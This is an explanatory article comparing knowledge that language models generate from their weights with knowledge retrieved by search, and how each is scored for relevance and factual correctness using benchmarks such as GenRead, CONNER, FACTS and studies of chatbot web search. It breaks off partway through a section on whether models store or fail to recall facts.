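# Knowledge that language models generate and knowledge they retrieve: factual reliability and filtering by selection

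## Generated and retrieved knowledge, and how each is judged

A large language model is a program that continues text, and people use such models to answer questions, hold conversations and write reports. The model can generate the information for a response from what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, or a search component can retrieve a passage from a document collection or the web. Researchers call the first source parametric knowledge, because the weights are the model's parameters, and the second retrieved or non-parametric knowledge. A snippet is a short passage from either source that a system offers as material for a response.

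Generated snippets tend to be at least as relevant as retrieved ones, but more of them are false. A system could in principle generate many snippets and keep only the good ones. In *Achieving Conversational Goals with Unsupervised Post-hoc Knowledge Injection*, Majumder, Jhamtani and colleagues (2022) reported a dialogue experiment in which selecting generated snippets for relevance and variety raised the factually correct share from 65% to 83%. How reliable such filtering is depends on where the snippets come from and what the selection method can measure about them.

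### Text from trained weights

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The network takes all the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product over the steps:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N}p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

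Training adjusts the weights so that this product is high for the text in a very large corpus. The formula has no term for truth, so a true sentence scores well to the extent that the corpus makes it likely.

Language models nevertheless store facts in their weights. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) surveys attempts to locate them. On one account, a model completes "The capital of Ireland is" in three stages. First, some layers add associated information to the internal representation of "Ireland". The relation "capital of" then moves to the last position in the sentence. Finally, in later layers, attention heads (components that move information between positions) extract "Dublin". There are competing hypotheses about whether particular regions of the network hold a fact or the connections between regions do.

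The idea of treating a language model as a store of facts goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019). A knowledge base is a database of triples such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Petroni and colleagues turned triples into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked how highly a model ranked the right word among about 21,000 candidates. BERT-large, a model with 340 million parameters, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of about 34,000 facts from Wikidata. A conventional system that extracted facts from text scored 33.8%, with generous help in matching names. Even when BERT-large was wrong, it usually produced a word of the right type. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it ranked Rome first and Florence, the correct answer, just behind. The right word was among the top ten in around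 60% of cases, nearly twice as often as it was first. Selection methods apply to cases like these, where a correct candidate exists but isn't the model's first choice.

Objections soon followed, based on two weaknesses that a database lookup does not have. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, describes experiments in which BERT's accuracy fell steeply when researchers added a negation or an irrelevant statement to the prompt, and others in which the model could guess answers from shallow cues in the wording.

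### Text from a search

The older way to find a passage is to count words. Term frequency–inverse document frequency (TF-IDF) gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a passage and the fewer passages in the collection contain it. The retriever turns the question and each passage into lists of weights, then returns the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. It can easily miss a passage that answers the question in different words.

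Dense retrieval replaces the word counts with learned vectors. One neural network encodes the question, another encodes each passage, and the inner product of the two vectors is the score. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, found that this beat BM25, a widely used word-counting method, by 9 to 19 percentage points in retrieval accuracy over the top 20 passages. Word overlap is still useful when a query depends on names. Both methods score passages by how closely they match the question, so a false passage can score highly.

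Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined search and generation in the design now known as RAG. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words, retrieved the best few for each question *x*, and passed each chunk *z* to a generator together with the question. In one version, the probability of an answer *y* is a sum over the retrieved chunks, weighted by how well each chunk matched:

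$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k}p(z\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,z)$$

The generator could still use its own knowledge when retrieval was added. On one set of questions, the system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which none of the retrieved chunks contained the answer.

The two lines of work have been close from the start. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) took the gap-filling test of Petroni and colleagues and added passages to the input. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a way to turn retrieved text into parametric knowledge. The model processes the retrieved evidence once, during training, and an added memory module learns to shift the model's later predictions to reflect it, so no search is needed when a question is asked.

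### Obtaining, selecting and writing

Systems that use snippets obtain candidates, select among them, and write a response from the selection. The dialogue system of Majumder and colleagues took a key phrase from the conversation and either completed prompts such as "Here is what I know about…" with GPT-2 large or searched a body of text, such as Yelp reviews, by TF-IDF. It then picked a small subset of the snippets, worked each one into a draft reply, and ranked the drafts. Simpler systems just place the chosen snippets in the prompt of a reader model, the model that writes the response.

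False statements can enter at the first step from either source, because a model can generate them and a corpus can contain them. Better prompts and a better corpus reduce their number, and they are the only remedies at that step.

Selection can only keep or discard candidate statements, which makes it the natural place for a filter. If every candidate is false, even the best selection method returns a false snippet. A poor method can make the results worse by discarding true candidates.

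When writing the reply, the reader model may garble a true snippet or add a false claim of its own. It may also override a false snippet with correct parametric knowledge, but the design of Majumder and colleagues made this unlikely. Its objective favoured replies worded like the snippet, a second constraint kept them consistent with the earlier conversation, and the final ranking favoured replies that varied in wording and were likely to fit the dialogue. A false snippet that fitted the conversation could meet all of these criteria.

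### Four properties that come apart

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much it costs to visit the fictional Ellery Ferry Museum. Entry has been free since 2025. Before that, an adult ticket cost £8. The chatbot has four snippets to work with.

| Snippet | Origin | Relevant? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to the museum is free. | Generated | Yes | Yes |
| An adult ticket costs £12 and includes a boat trip. | Generated | Yes | No |
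| The museum occupies a former rope factory. | Generated | No | Yes |
| An adult ticket costs £8. | Retrieved from a 2023 visitor guide | Yes | No longer |

Relevance is how closely a snippet relates to the question, whether or not it is true. The £12 snippet is as relevant as the correct one, and a scoring model might well rank it higher because of its detail. Factual correctness is whether the statement is true. *Beyond Factuality* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) uses a more practical definition, whether external evidence can verify the information, so a true statement that nobody has written down fails its test.

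Faithfulness is how closely a response keeps to the text that the reader model received. If the model receives the £12 snippet and replies "Tickets are £12, boat trip included", the reply is faithful but false. If it receives the visitor guide and replies that entry is free, the reply is correct but unfaithful. Faithfulness and factual accuracy also vary separately in real models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro scored almost equally on keeping to a supplied document, at 69.9% and 69.0%, but scored 30.7% and 76.4% on factual questions without any outside text.

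The word "hallucination" is used on both sides of this divide, so without a qualifier it doesn't specify what went wrong. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, follow earlier work in separating factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts or which nobody can verify, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the input or contradict themselves. They also point out that a model can add a true detail that is absent from its source.

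A set of snippets has coverage if at least one of them contains a correct answer, however many others are false. The four museum snippets have coverage and a factual share of one half. A set containing only the rope-factory snippet has a factual share of 100% but no coverage, so a filter that raises the factual share can still leave the question unanswered. Retrieval researchers often report something close to coverage. When Lewis and colleagues tested their system on claims about Wikipedia, the top result came from an article that annotators had marked as evidence in 71% of cases, and the top ten included such an article in 90%.

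### How researchers score factual correctness

Having people judge claims is slow and expensive, and their judgments are less reliable than one would hope. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), experienced fact-checkers judged claims from AI answers about politics. Their agreement reached only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They mostly disagreed about how strict to be, such as whether "most states openly say" holds if many do. Experts also make outright errors. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists checked AI-written research reports in their own fields, with claims whose answers were known hidden among the rest. The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Four in five of those claims contained an error that the researchers had planted or adapted from real failures, so the figure largely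 reflects how often experts miss plausible mistakes. Accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which the specialists judged verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI checkers instead of checking claims from scratch.

A judge who must give one verdict on a whole passage faces a further problem, since most passages mix true and false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore split a text into single claims and compute the fraction that a chosen source supports. For a text *y* with claims *A* and a source *C*, the score is

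$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\mathbb{1}[\,a\text{ is supported by }C\,]$$

If the Ellery museum did offer a boat trip with entry, the £12 snippet would score one half instead of zero. The weakness of this method is that splitting a text can change its meaning. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) cites evidence that aggressive splitting removes context, while *TriQua* (2026) found that a splitter designed to restore context sometimes added information that was not in the text. Careful splitting can do little damage. *VetScore* (2026) reports that a manual check of 120 segments found problems in 11, most of them minor.

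Entailment scoring automates the verdict. A language inference model receives a piece of evidence and a statement, and classifies the statement as entailed, refuted or neither. Chen and colleagues retrieve several pieces of evidence *e* for each sentence *s* of a snippet, keep the best match for each sentence, and in the strict version let the weakest sentence set the score for the whole:

$$S=\min_i\,\max_j\;\mathrm{NLI}(s_i,e_{i,j})$$

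A snippet fails if any of its sentences is unsupported. But the verdict can't be more reliable than the evidence. A checker that uses the 2023 visitor guide will pass the outdated £8 snippet and fail the true one. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that some verifiers accepted ambiguous or outdated evidence, and others passed claims with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim into parts before checking it improved verdicts when each part had its own matching evidence, but didn't help or made them worse when the checker reused the whole claim's evidence for each part.

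Many recent evaluations rely entirely on a language model with web access to judge claims. Wilde and colleagues' version reached an F1 score of 0.69 against expert labels (1 would be perfect), and it was more reliable when it confirmed claims than when it rejected them. Small differences between two systems in their share of factual claims therefore deserve caution, whether people or models did the judging.

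### Why retrieved text can be false

A retrieved passage existed before the question was asked, but it may be outdated or may never have been true. To measure the effect of age, Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and ran their system with a copy of Wikipedia from each date. The system named about 70% of the leaders correctly when the copy and the question matched in date. With the 2016 copy, it named only 4% of the 2018 leaders correctly, even though the retriever was working as designed.

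Sources also contain mistakes. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article that said the film-maker Sajid Nadiadwala had won several awards for a film, while a table in the same article listed only one. Huang and colleagues argue that, for research questions, a cited paper may support a claim and still be disputed, superseded or cherry-picked. Some corpora, such as collections of restaurant reviews, record personal opinions and contain little that anyone could verify.

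Answers written with the help of web search still contain errors. Wilde and colleagues gave four leading models of May 2026 access to web search and asked them about politics and current events. At least one false claim appeared in 8.9% of the responses from GPT-5.5 and in 42.9% of those from Grok 4.3. The error rates for individual claims were much lower, between 0.85% and 4.3%, because a typical response contained more than ten claims. Citing good sources did not prevent errors. Claude Opus 4.7 cited the best sources on average, but 41.1% of its responses contained a false claim. These figures include both errors in the sources and errors that the models introduced while writing, and only checking the snippets can distinguish them.

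## How generated and retrieved text compare in relevance and factual correctness

Until 2022, systems that needed outside knowledge usually retrieved it. Experiments showed that a model's answers also improve when it writes its own background passage, sometimes more than when it is given a retrieved one, even though a passage generated from the weights contains nothing the model didn't already have. Researchers measured only later whether these passages were true.

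### Writing a document instead of finding one

Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022) argued in *Generate Rather Than Retrieve* that retrieval has built-in weaknesses. A retrieval system cuts its corpus into chunks before anyone asks a question, so the chunk with the answer often also contains a lot of irrelevant text. A dense retriever compares the question and the chunk only as two finished vectors, never word by word. It must also encode and store every chunk, which limits the size of the encoder. A language model that writes a passage has the question in its input at every step and doesn't need to process a corpus first.

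Their method, GenRead, first gives a model the question with an instruction such as "Generate a background document to answer the given question". It then gives the question and the new document to a reader model, which writes the answer. In principle, the probability of an answer is the same weighted sum as in RAG, with generated documents in place of retrieved chunks. But nobody can sum over every document that a model might write, so Yu and colleagues' basic version uses a single document, which the model writes by choosing the most probable token at each step.

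The tests of GenRead used three sets of factual questions. Natural Questions (NQ) contains real Google queries, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and WebQuestions (WebQ) contains questions with answers in a public database. The measure was exact match, the percentage of answers identical to one on a list of acceptable answers, ignoring small formatting differences. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, wrote the documents and served as the reader. It was not trained on these datasets, whereas the dense retriever DPR, from Karpukhin and colleagues, was.

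| Text that InstructGPT received | NQ | TriviaQA | WebQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 57.5 | 18.6 |
| Wikipedia passage from BM25 (word counting) | 19.7 | 52.2 | 15.8 |
| Wikipedia passage from DPR | 29.1 | 53.8 | 20.2 |
| Google result | 28.8 | 58.8 | 20.4 |
| Document by InstructGPT itself | 28.0 | 59.0 | 24.6 |

A generated document raised the score on every dataset, by 1.5 to 7.1 points, even though the same model wrote it and read it. Yu and colleagues suggest that writing a document is closer to what the model did in training than answering a question directly, so it makes better use of the model's stored knowledge. Poorly chosen passages retrieved with BM25 lowered InstructGPT's score on all three datasets compared with giving it no text.

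Generated documents did about as well as Google results on NQ and TriviaQA and four points better on WebQ. They did worse on FEVER, a set of claims to verify, where InstructGPT reached 80.4% accuracy with its own documents and 82.9% with Google results. A claim already contains most of the words a search needs, so retrieval is easier for a claim than for a question.

Yu and colleagues also trained a smaller reader, with 3 billion parameters, on each dataset and gave it ten documents per question. The reader scored 71.6 on TriviaQA and 54.4 on WebQ with documents generated from prompts designed to make them differ, compared with 66.3 and 50.8 with DPR passages.

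On NQ, by contrast, DPR passages scored higher than generated documents, at 50.1 against 45.6. Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to questions whose answers change over time. Google results scored only 45.0, although Google's index was up to date, probably in part because the answer key records what was correct when it was compiled, so a newer answer counts as wrong. Generation is still at a disadvantage on such questions, because an operator can quickly replace an outdated corpus, whereas a model with outdated knowledge probably needs more training.

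GenRead did better partly because its documents were easier to use. Yu and colleagues compared how often the reader found the correct answer when both the retrieved and the generated documents contained it. With generated documents, the reader was right 64.0% of the time on NQ, 86.8% on TriviaQA and 66.7% on WebQ, compared with at most 63.1%, 83.7% and 63.8% with retrieved documents. For the question of which city had Zeus as its patron god, DPR's first passage was about the ancient Olympic Games and mentioned in passing that they took place at a sanctuary in Olympia. InstructGPT's document began by stating that Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, so a reader could copy the answer instead of having to infer it.

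Using both sources gave the best results. Merging retrieved and generated documents raised exact match by an average of 5.7 points over DPR alone and 4.4 over generation alone. Scores still improved when Yu and colleagues kept the total number of documents the same by replacing ten of DPR's documents with ten generated ones. The gain therefore can't come just from reading more text, and the generated documents must have contained useful information that DPR's lower-ranked documents lacked.

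Exact match checks only the short final answer, so these scores don't measure how much of the generated text was true. An answer may be correct even if every other detail in the document used to produce it is wrong. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that false statements in the documents could lead to wrong answers. They also warned that generated documents favour names and terms that are common in the training data.

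### How relevant and how factual the snippets were

Chen and colleagues examined the snippets themselves. They drew 500 random examples each from NQ and Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of conversations that draw on Wikipedia articles. For each example, DPR retrieved a snippet and three language models each generated one: FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters, LLaMA with 65 billion, and ChatGPT. Their set of measures, CONNER, doesn't use a reference passage, because a generated snippet can be good without resembling the passage an annotator chose.

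The factuality measure is the entailment score described earlier, with separate figures for how far the evidence supports the snippets, contradicts them or does neither. For relevance, a ranking model takes the query and the snippet together as input and returns a score between 0 and 1. It was trained on Bing search results that people had labelled.

Two further measures concern the effect on the reader model. Validity is the factual accuracy of its answer. On NQ, a language inference model decides whether the answer follows from the reference answer, so "PRC" can match "China". Conversations have no single right reply, so there the measure looks for the piece of evidence that best supports the reply. Helpfulness compares the reader's loss *L* (how improbable it finds the correct answer *a* to the query *q*) when it has the snippet *k* with its average loss when it has one of *u* randomly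 chosen snippets:

$$S_{\text{help}}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{L(q,k,a)}{\frac{1}{u}\sum_{i=1}^{u}L(q,k_i^-,a)}\right)$$

A snippet that does no better than a random one scores 0, and one that makes the reader certain of the correct answer scores 1.

Chen and colleagues also had three annotators rate a sample of the results. On NQ, the factuality scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.63 to 0.66 for all four sources, where 1 would be perfect. The correlations for relevance varied more, from 0.37 for FLAN-T5 to 0.69 for DPR.

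The table gives the results for models that had no worked examples in the prompt.

| Dataset | Source | Supported | Unverified | Contradicted | Relevance | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | DPR | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.75 | 36.9% |
| NQ | ChatGPT | 83.6% | 13.6% | 2.8% | 0.85 | 43.4% |
| NQ | LLaMA | 94.2% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.73 | 42.0% |
| NQ | FLAN-T5 | 58.4% | 27.8% | 13.8% | 0.68 | 32.5% |
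| Dialogue | DPR | 92.0% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.09 | 61.5% |
| Dialogue | ChatGPT | 88.5% | 10.4% | 1.1% | 0.53 | 59.8% |
| Dialogue | LLaMA | 89.5% | 8.9% | 1.7% | 0.50 | 63.5% |
| Dialogue | FLAN-T5 | 77.9% | 17.3% | 4.8% | 0.38 | 57.0% |

On NQ, only ChatGPT generated snippets that were more relevant than DPR's, but the share supported by evidence was 14 percentage points lower. LLaMA's snippets were nearly as factual as DPR's and slightly less relevant, while FLAN-T5's were worse on both measures. Retrieved text was more factual than generated text in every comparison.

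In the conversations, all three models generated far more relevant text than DPR retrieved, and DPR's relevance score fell to 0.09. DPR was trained to match questions to Wikipedia passages, and a remark in a conversation often isn't a question. Its passages were also much longer than the snippets the conversations needed. A retriever trained on dialogue would presumably have done better, so the size of this gap is due more to DPR than to retrieval in general.

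Most of ChatGPT's shortfall in factuality was text that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted. On NQ, 13.6% of its snippets were of this kind, and only 2.8% contradicted the evidence. In the conversations, ChatGPT and LLaMA contradicted the evidence less often than DPR did. A filter that keeps only supported snippets would discard about one in six of ChatGPT's on NQ, including an unknown number of correct ones, because an unverified statement may well be true.

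The design of the comparison also favours retrieval. DPR's passages came from Wikipedia, and Chen and colleagues checked them mainly against Wikipedia. A Wikipedia passage will nearly always be supported by Wikipedia, even when the article is wrong, so the 97.8% partly measures how well the checker works. A true statement from elsewhere in ChatGPT's training data doesn't have this advantage. Scoring whole sentences creates a bias in the other direction, because it can miss the smaller mistakes that Chen and colleagues noticed language models often make, for instance in numbers, dates and names.

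Worked examples in the prompt did not reliably help. They made the snippets longer, and LLaMA's supported share on NQ fell from 94.2% to 89.0%. ChatGPT's rose slightly, from 83.6% to 86.1%, and its relevance rose from 0.85 to 0.92. Larger versions of LLaMA and FLAN-T5 consistently wrote snippets that were more useful to the reader, but not always more factual or more relevant.

### Why less factual snippets could produce better answers

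On NQ, the reader's answers scored 43.4% for validity with ChatGPT's snippets and 36.9% with DPR's, even though DPR's snippets were more often true. To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues examined how the properties of individual snippets correlated with the validity of the answers.

| Correlation with validity on NQ | Relevance | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| DPR's snippets | 0.19 | 0.04 |
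| Generated snippets | −0.02 | 0.15 |

Their interpretation is that whether an answer is correct depends on the relevance of retrieved passages, since nearly all of them are true, but on the factual correctness of generated passages, since nearly all of them are on topic. On average, irrelevance prevented more correct answers than factual errors did.

The explanation is plausible, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. The strongest of the four is only 0.19. Almost all of DPR's snippets were factual, and a property that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything. If half of the snippets had been false, factuality might have mattered a great deal. The correlations show what limited these sources, but they don't establish that factuality is unimportant for a reader model.

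A false statement in a passage did not affect the reader's answer as long as it was not about what the question asked for. Asked who wrote the song "The Glory of Love", LLaMA correctly named Billy Hill but got some less important details wrong, and the reader still answered correctly. FLAN-T5 named Irving Berlin, and the reader repeated the mistake. For a question about rain with a high concentration of acids, DPR returned a passage that was accurate but about ice pellets and sleet, and the reader answered "icy rain".

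That is somewhat reassuring for a system that returns short answers. But a system that writes full replies can tolerate fewer errors, because its replies may include the less important details, especially if it favours replies worded like the snippet, as Majumder and colleagues' system did.

In the conversations, ChatGPT's advantage in validity disappeared, even though DPR's snippets were almost entirely irrelevant. Replies scored 59.8% with ChatGPT's snippets, 61.5% with DPR's and 63.5% with LLaMA's. The definition of validity probably explains much of this. A reply counts as valid if some piece of evidence supports it, whether or not it fits what the other person said, so a true but irrelevant reply can score well. Helpfulness does take the conversation into account, and on that measure DPR's snippets scored 0.00, no better than random text, while ChatGPT's scored 0.10. The correlations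 are consistent with this explanation. Among DPR's snippets for conversations, relevance had a correlation of 0.27 with helpfulness and −0.06 with validity. For generated snippets, factuality correlated with validity at 0.24, more strongly than on NQ.

### Newer models with and without search

Both generation and retrieval have changed since 2023. Models store more knowledge, and many now generate their own search queries and use the results to search again. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, published by Cheng and colleagues in December 2025, reports scores for fifteen models and has separate parts for memory and search.

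The memory part, FACTS Parametric, contains 2,104 questions, such as who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*, with short answers that appear in Wikipedia. To keep the test difficult, Cheng and colleagues included only questions that five openly available models had all failed to answer. FACTS Search contains 1,884 questions, many of which require several steps. For example, to name the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*, a model must first identify the creator and then compare the dates of the films. Every model used the same search engine, and they averaged between three and five searches per question.

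| Model | Memory: correct | Declined | Wrong | Search: correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 7.9% | 33.6% | 75.3% | 5.4% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31.0% | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5% | 14.0% | 55.5% | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% | 67.9% | 22.5% | 9.6% |

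The "wrong" columns are the remainder after subtracting the other two, and may include a few answers that the grader could not classify. The models differ much more in what they can recall than in what they can find. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more than half of the memory questions incorrectly, but it gave fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro on the search questions.

The difference between the two halves of a row doesn't measure the effect of search, because the questions are different. Cheng and colleagues removed from the search part every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory, so the remaining questions would have been hard for any model without search. In their one comparison on shared questions, made before that filtering, Gemini models of the time answered 30% of one group of two-step questions without search and 38% with it. Access to the web was evidently not enough,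 because the models also had to work out what to look for.

Models have since become better at both. According to Google DeepMind (2025), Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the memory questions and 55% fewer on the search questions. Accuracy also rose from 54.5% to 72.1% on the 1,000 short factual questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which removed incorrect labels and near-duplicates from an older OpenAI test.

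Accuracy alone doesn't measure how much false text a model produces, because models differ in how often they decline to answer. GPT-5 mini recalled far less than GPT-5 but also gave about half as many wrong answers, since it declined two thirds of the questions. Anthropic's recent models show the same trade-off. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's evaluations, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of a set of hard questions correctly without search, was unsure about 12.9%, and got the remaining 27% wrong. The older Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly. Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declines closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

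OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results for several models on the same tests with and without web access. The tests call for longer texts, and the score is the share of claims that are false. One of the models is gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers. The chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows its results from memory, and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows its results with web access.

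| Share of false claims, gpt-5-thinking | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, questions about concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, questions about objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Web access helped most with biographies, where the error rate without it was highest. All these rates are low compared with the share of unsupported text in ChatGPT's snippets from 2023, though the questions and checking methods differ too much for a direct comparison. The rates are higher in ordinary use. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of the claims from gpt-5-thinking were incorrect and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, compared with 12.9% and 20.6% for the older GPT-4o.

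A filter has to be more precise when fewer claims are false. Suppose that 37 of 1,000 generated claims are false, which is the rate for biographies without browsing. A filter that catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones would remove about 30 false claims and 48 true ones. It may still be worth using, but the same filter does much better when a third of the claims are false, removing about 267 false claims and 33 true ones.

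### Search in everyday conversations

Test questions poorly represent what people ask chatbots, so for *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek to donate their chat histories. The 613 donors provided 171,264 conversations, mostly with ChatGPT. ChatGPT searched the web in about 6% of its turns, though the share had been rising for years. Searches were most frequent for topics such as travel, shopping and the weather, and rare for programming and mathematics. Many of the turns without a search needed no facts about the world, but when they did, the facts mostly had to come from the model's memory or from the user.

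To measure the effect of search, Amani and colleagues took the opening messages of 1,000 ChatGPT conversations, half of which had originally triggered a search, and sent them to four current models. Each model could use search, and when it did, the researchers had it answer the same message again with search switched off. Another model, gpt-5.6-luna, rated how factual the responses were on a scale of up to 5.

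| Model | Messages for which it searched | Factuality with search | Same messages, search off | Messages for which it chose not to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Search made three of the models more factual, by 0.5 to 0.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became slightly less factual. The drop was only 0.12 points, but it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004).

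Amani and colleagues do not explain this result. Claude may have searched too readily. It searched for 83% of the messages, including many that it could presumably have answered well from memory, whereas GPT-5.3-chat searched for only 14% and had more to gain from each search. But Grok searched almost as often as Claude and still improved. Low-quality forums do not obviously explain the result either, since in the donated conversations Reddit and YouTube were among the main sources for ChatGPT and Grok but did not appear in Claude's search results. The result may not apply to later models, since Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" in the successor, Sonnet 5.

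Chen and colleagues found an advantage in relevance for ChatGPT's snippets, but it did not carry over to these responses. With search on, GPT-5.3-chat's relevance score rose from 3.26 to 4.06 and DeepSeek's from 3.48 to 3.74. Grok's hardly changed, and Claude's fell from 3.85 to 3.72. These scores are for finished responses, and a model that can rephrase its query and ignore useless results is more likely to stay on topic than a reader with a single passage from DPR.

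All four models scored highest on the messages for which they did not search, shown in the last column of the table. Those messages were probably easier, because the models tend to search when a question is difficult, so the scores do not show that answering from memory works better than searching. The models also searched for different sets of messages, so one model's gain cannot be compared directly with another's.

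The automated ratings are another weak point. Amani and colleagues had three people rate 30 of the responses, and on factuality the judge came within one point of their median rating only 67% of the time. The human ratings were not a reliable standard either. They were usually within a point of one another, but their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.005, where 0 is chance level. Random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of responses, but a systematic preference, such as one for responses that cite sources, would not. The large gains for three of the models are therefore more credible than the small loss for Claude.

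Amani and colleagues also split the responses from conversations with searches into single claims and looked for support for each claim in the pages the search had returned. ChatGPT's claims scored 3.47 for factuality when they matched the source cited directly after them, 3.35 when they matched another cited page, and 3.33 when they matched a page the response never cited. Claims that none of the pages supported scored 2.84. These unsupported claims made up at least 15% to 20% of the total.

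| Platform | Claim matches the source cited after it | Ungrounded claim |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.47 | 2.84 |
| Claude | 3.92 | 3.31 |
| Grok | 4.40 | 3.40 |
| DeepSeek | 4.17 | 3.92 |

Ungrounded claims scored lower than cited ones on all four platforms, although the estimate for Claude's ungrounded claims is too imprecise to be useful (confidence interval 2.51 to 4.20). They also scored lower in the replayed messages for each of the three models with citation data.

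Amani and colleagues could only infer where a claim came from, so these figures don't directly compare memory and retrieval. An ungrounded claim may come from the model's weights, but it may also be a conclusion the model drew from several pages, or come from a page that the researchers' software failed to read properly. Conversely, a model may already have known a claim that a page supports. True claims are also easier to find support for than false ones, so the supported claims would probably score higher even if a model had written every claim from memory.

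Support from a search result did not guarantee that a claim was true. ChatGPT's best-supported claims averaged 3.47 out of 5, well below what the 97.8% for DPR's passages might suggest. The two figures come from different judges and scales, but the sources also differ. DPR searched only Wikipedia, while ChatGPT searches the web, where Reddit and YouTube are among the most frequent results.

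## Why text written from memory contains false statements

On the memory questions of the FACTS Leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a wrong answer more than half the time. That figure doesn't separate facts the model had never stored from facts it had stored but could not recall. Neither failure fully explains a false answer, because the model could say it doesn't know. It states something false instead because of how developers train and grade models. The cause of an error also affects whether the model repeats it when someone asks again, and so how easily a filter can catch it.

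### Storing a fact and recalling it

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They could not inspect the weights of commercial models, so they defined both by how a model behaves. They define a fact as a link between two things, in the order a Wikipedia article mentions them. For the fact "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club", a direct question is "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and a reverse question is "Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

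Researchers tested whether a model had encoded a fact, meaning stored it in its weights, by giving it the article's text up to the words that complete the fact and letting it continue. Because chat models don't always continue a text as expected, another task replaced the last sentence with a direct question. The researchers tested whether the model knew the fact by asking two direct and two reverse questions, in different wordings, without showing it the article.

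The model answered every question *q* eight times. Its grade *g*(*q*) was the share of correct answers among those that a grading model could classify as correct or incorrect. For a fact *f* with encoding tasks *E<sub>f</sub>* and questions *Q<sub>f</sub>*, the definitions are:

$$\text{encoded: }\;\exists\,q\in E_f,\;g(q)>0.5\qquad\qquad\text{known: }\;\forall\,q\in Q_f,\;g(q)>0.5$$

The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one" and ∀ means "for every". A model has therefore encoded a fact if it is usually right on either of the two article tasks, but it knows the fact only if it is usually right on all four questions. The test for encoding is looser because one success under favourable conditions is evidence that the fact is somewhere in the weights, whereas dependable recall should not vary with the wording or direction of a question.

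Calderon and colleagues applied the test to 13 models from Google and OpenAI, using 2,150 facts and collecting about 4.5 million responses. The strongest models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25–33% when they answered directly, and still failed on 11–12% when they wrote intermediate reasoning, called thinking, before answering.

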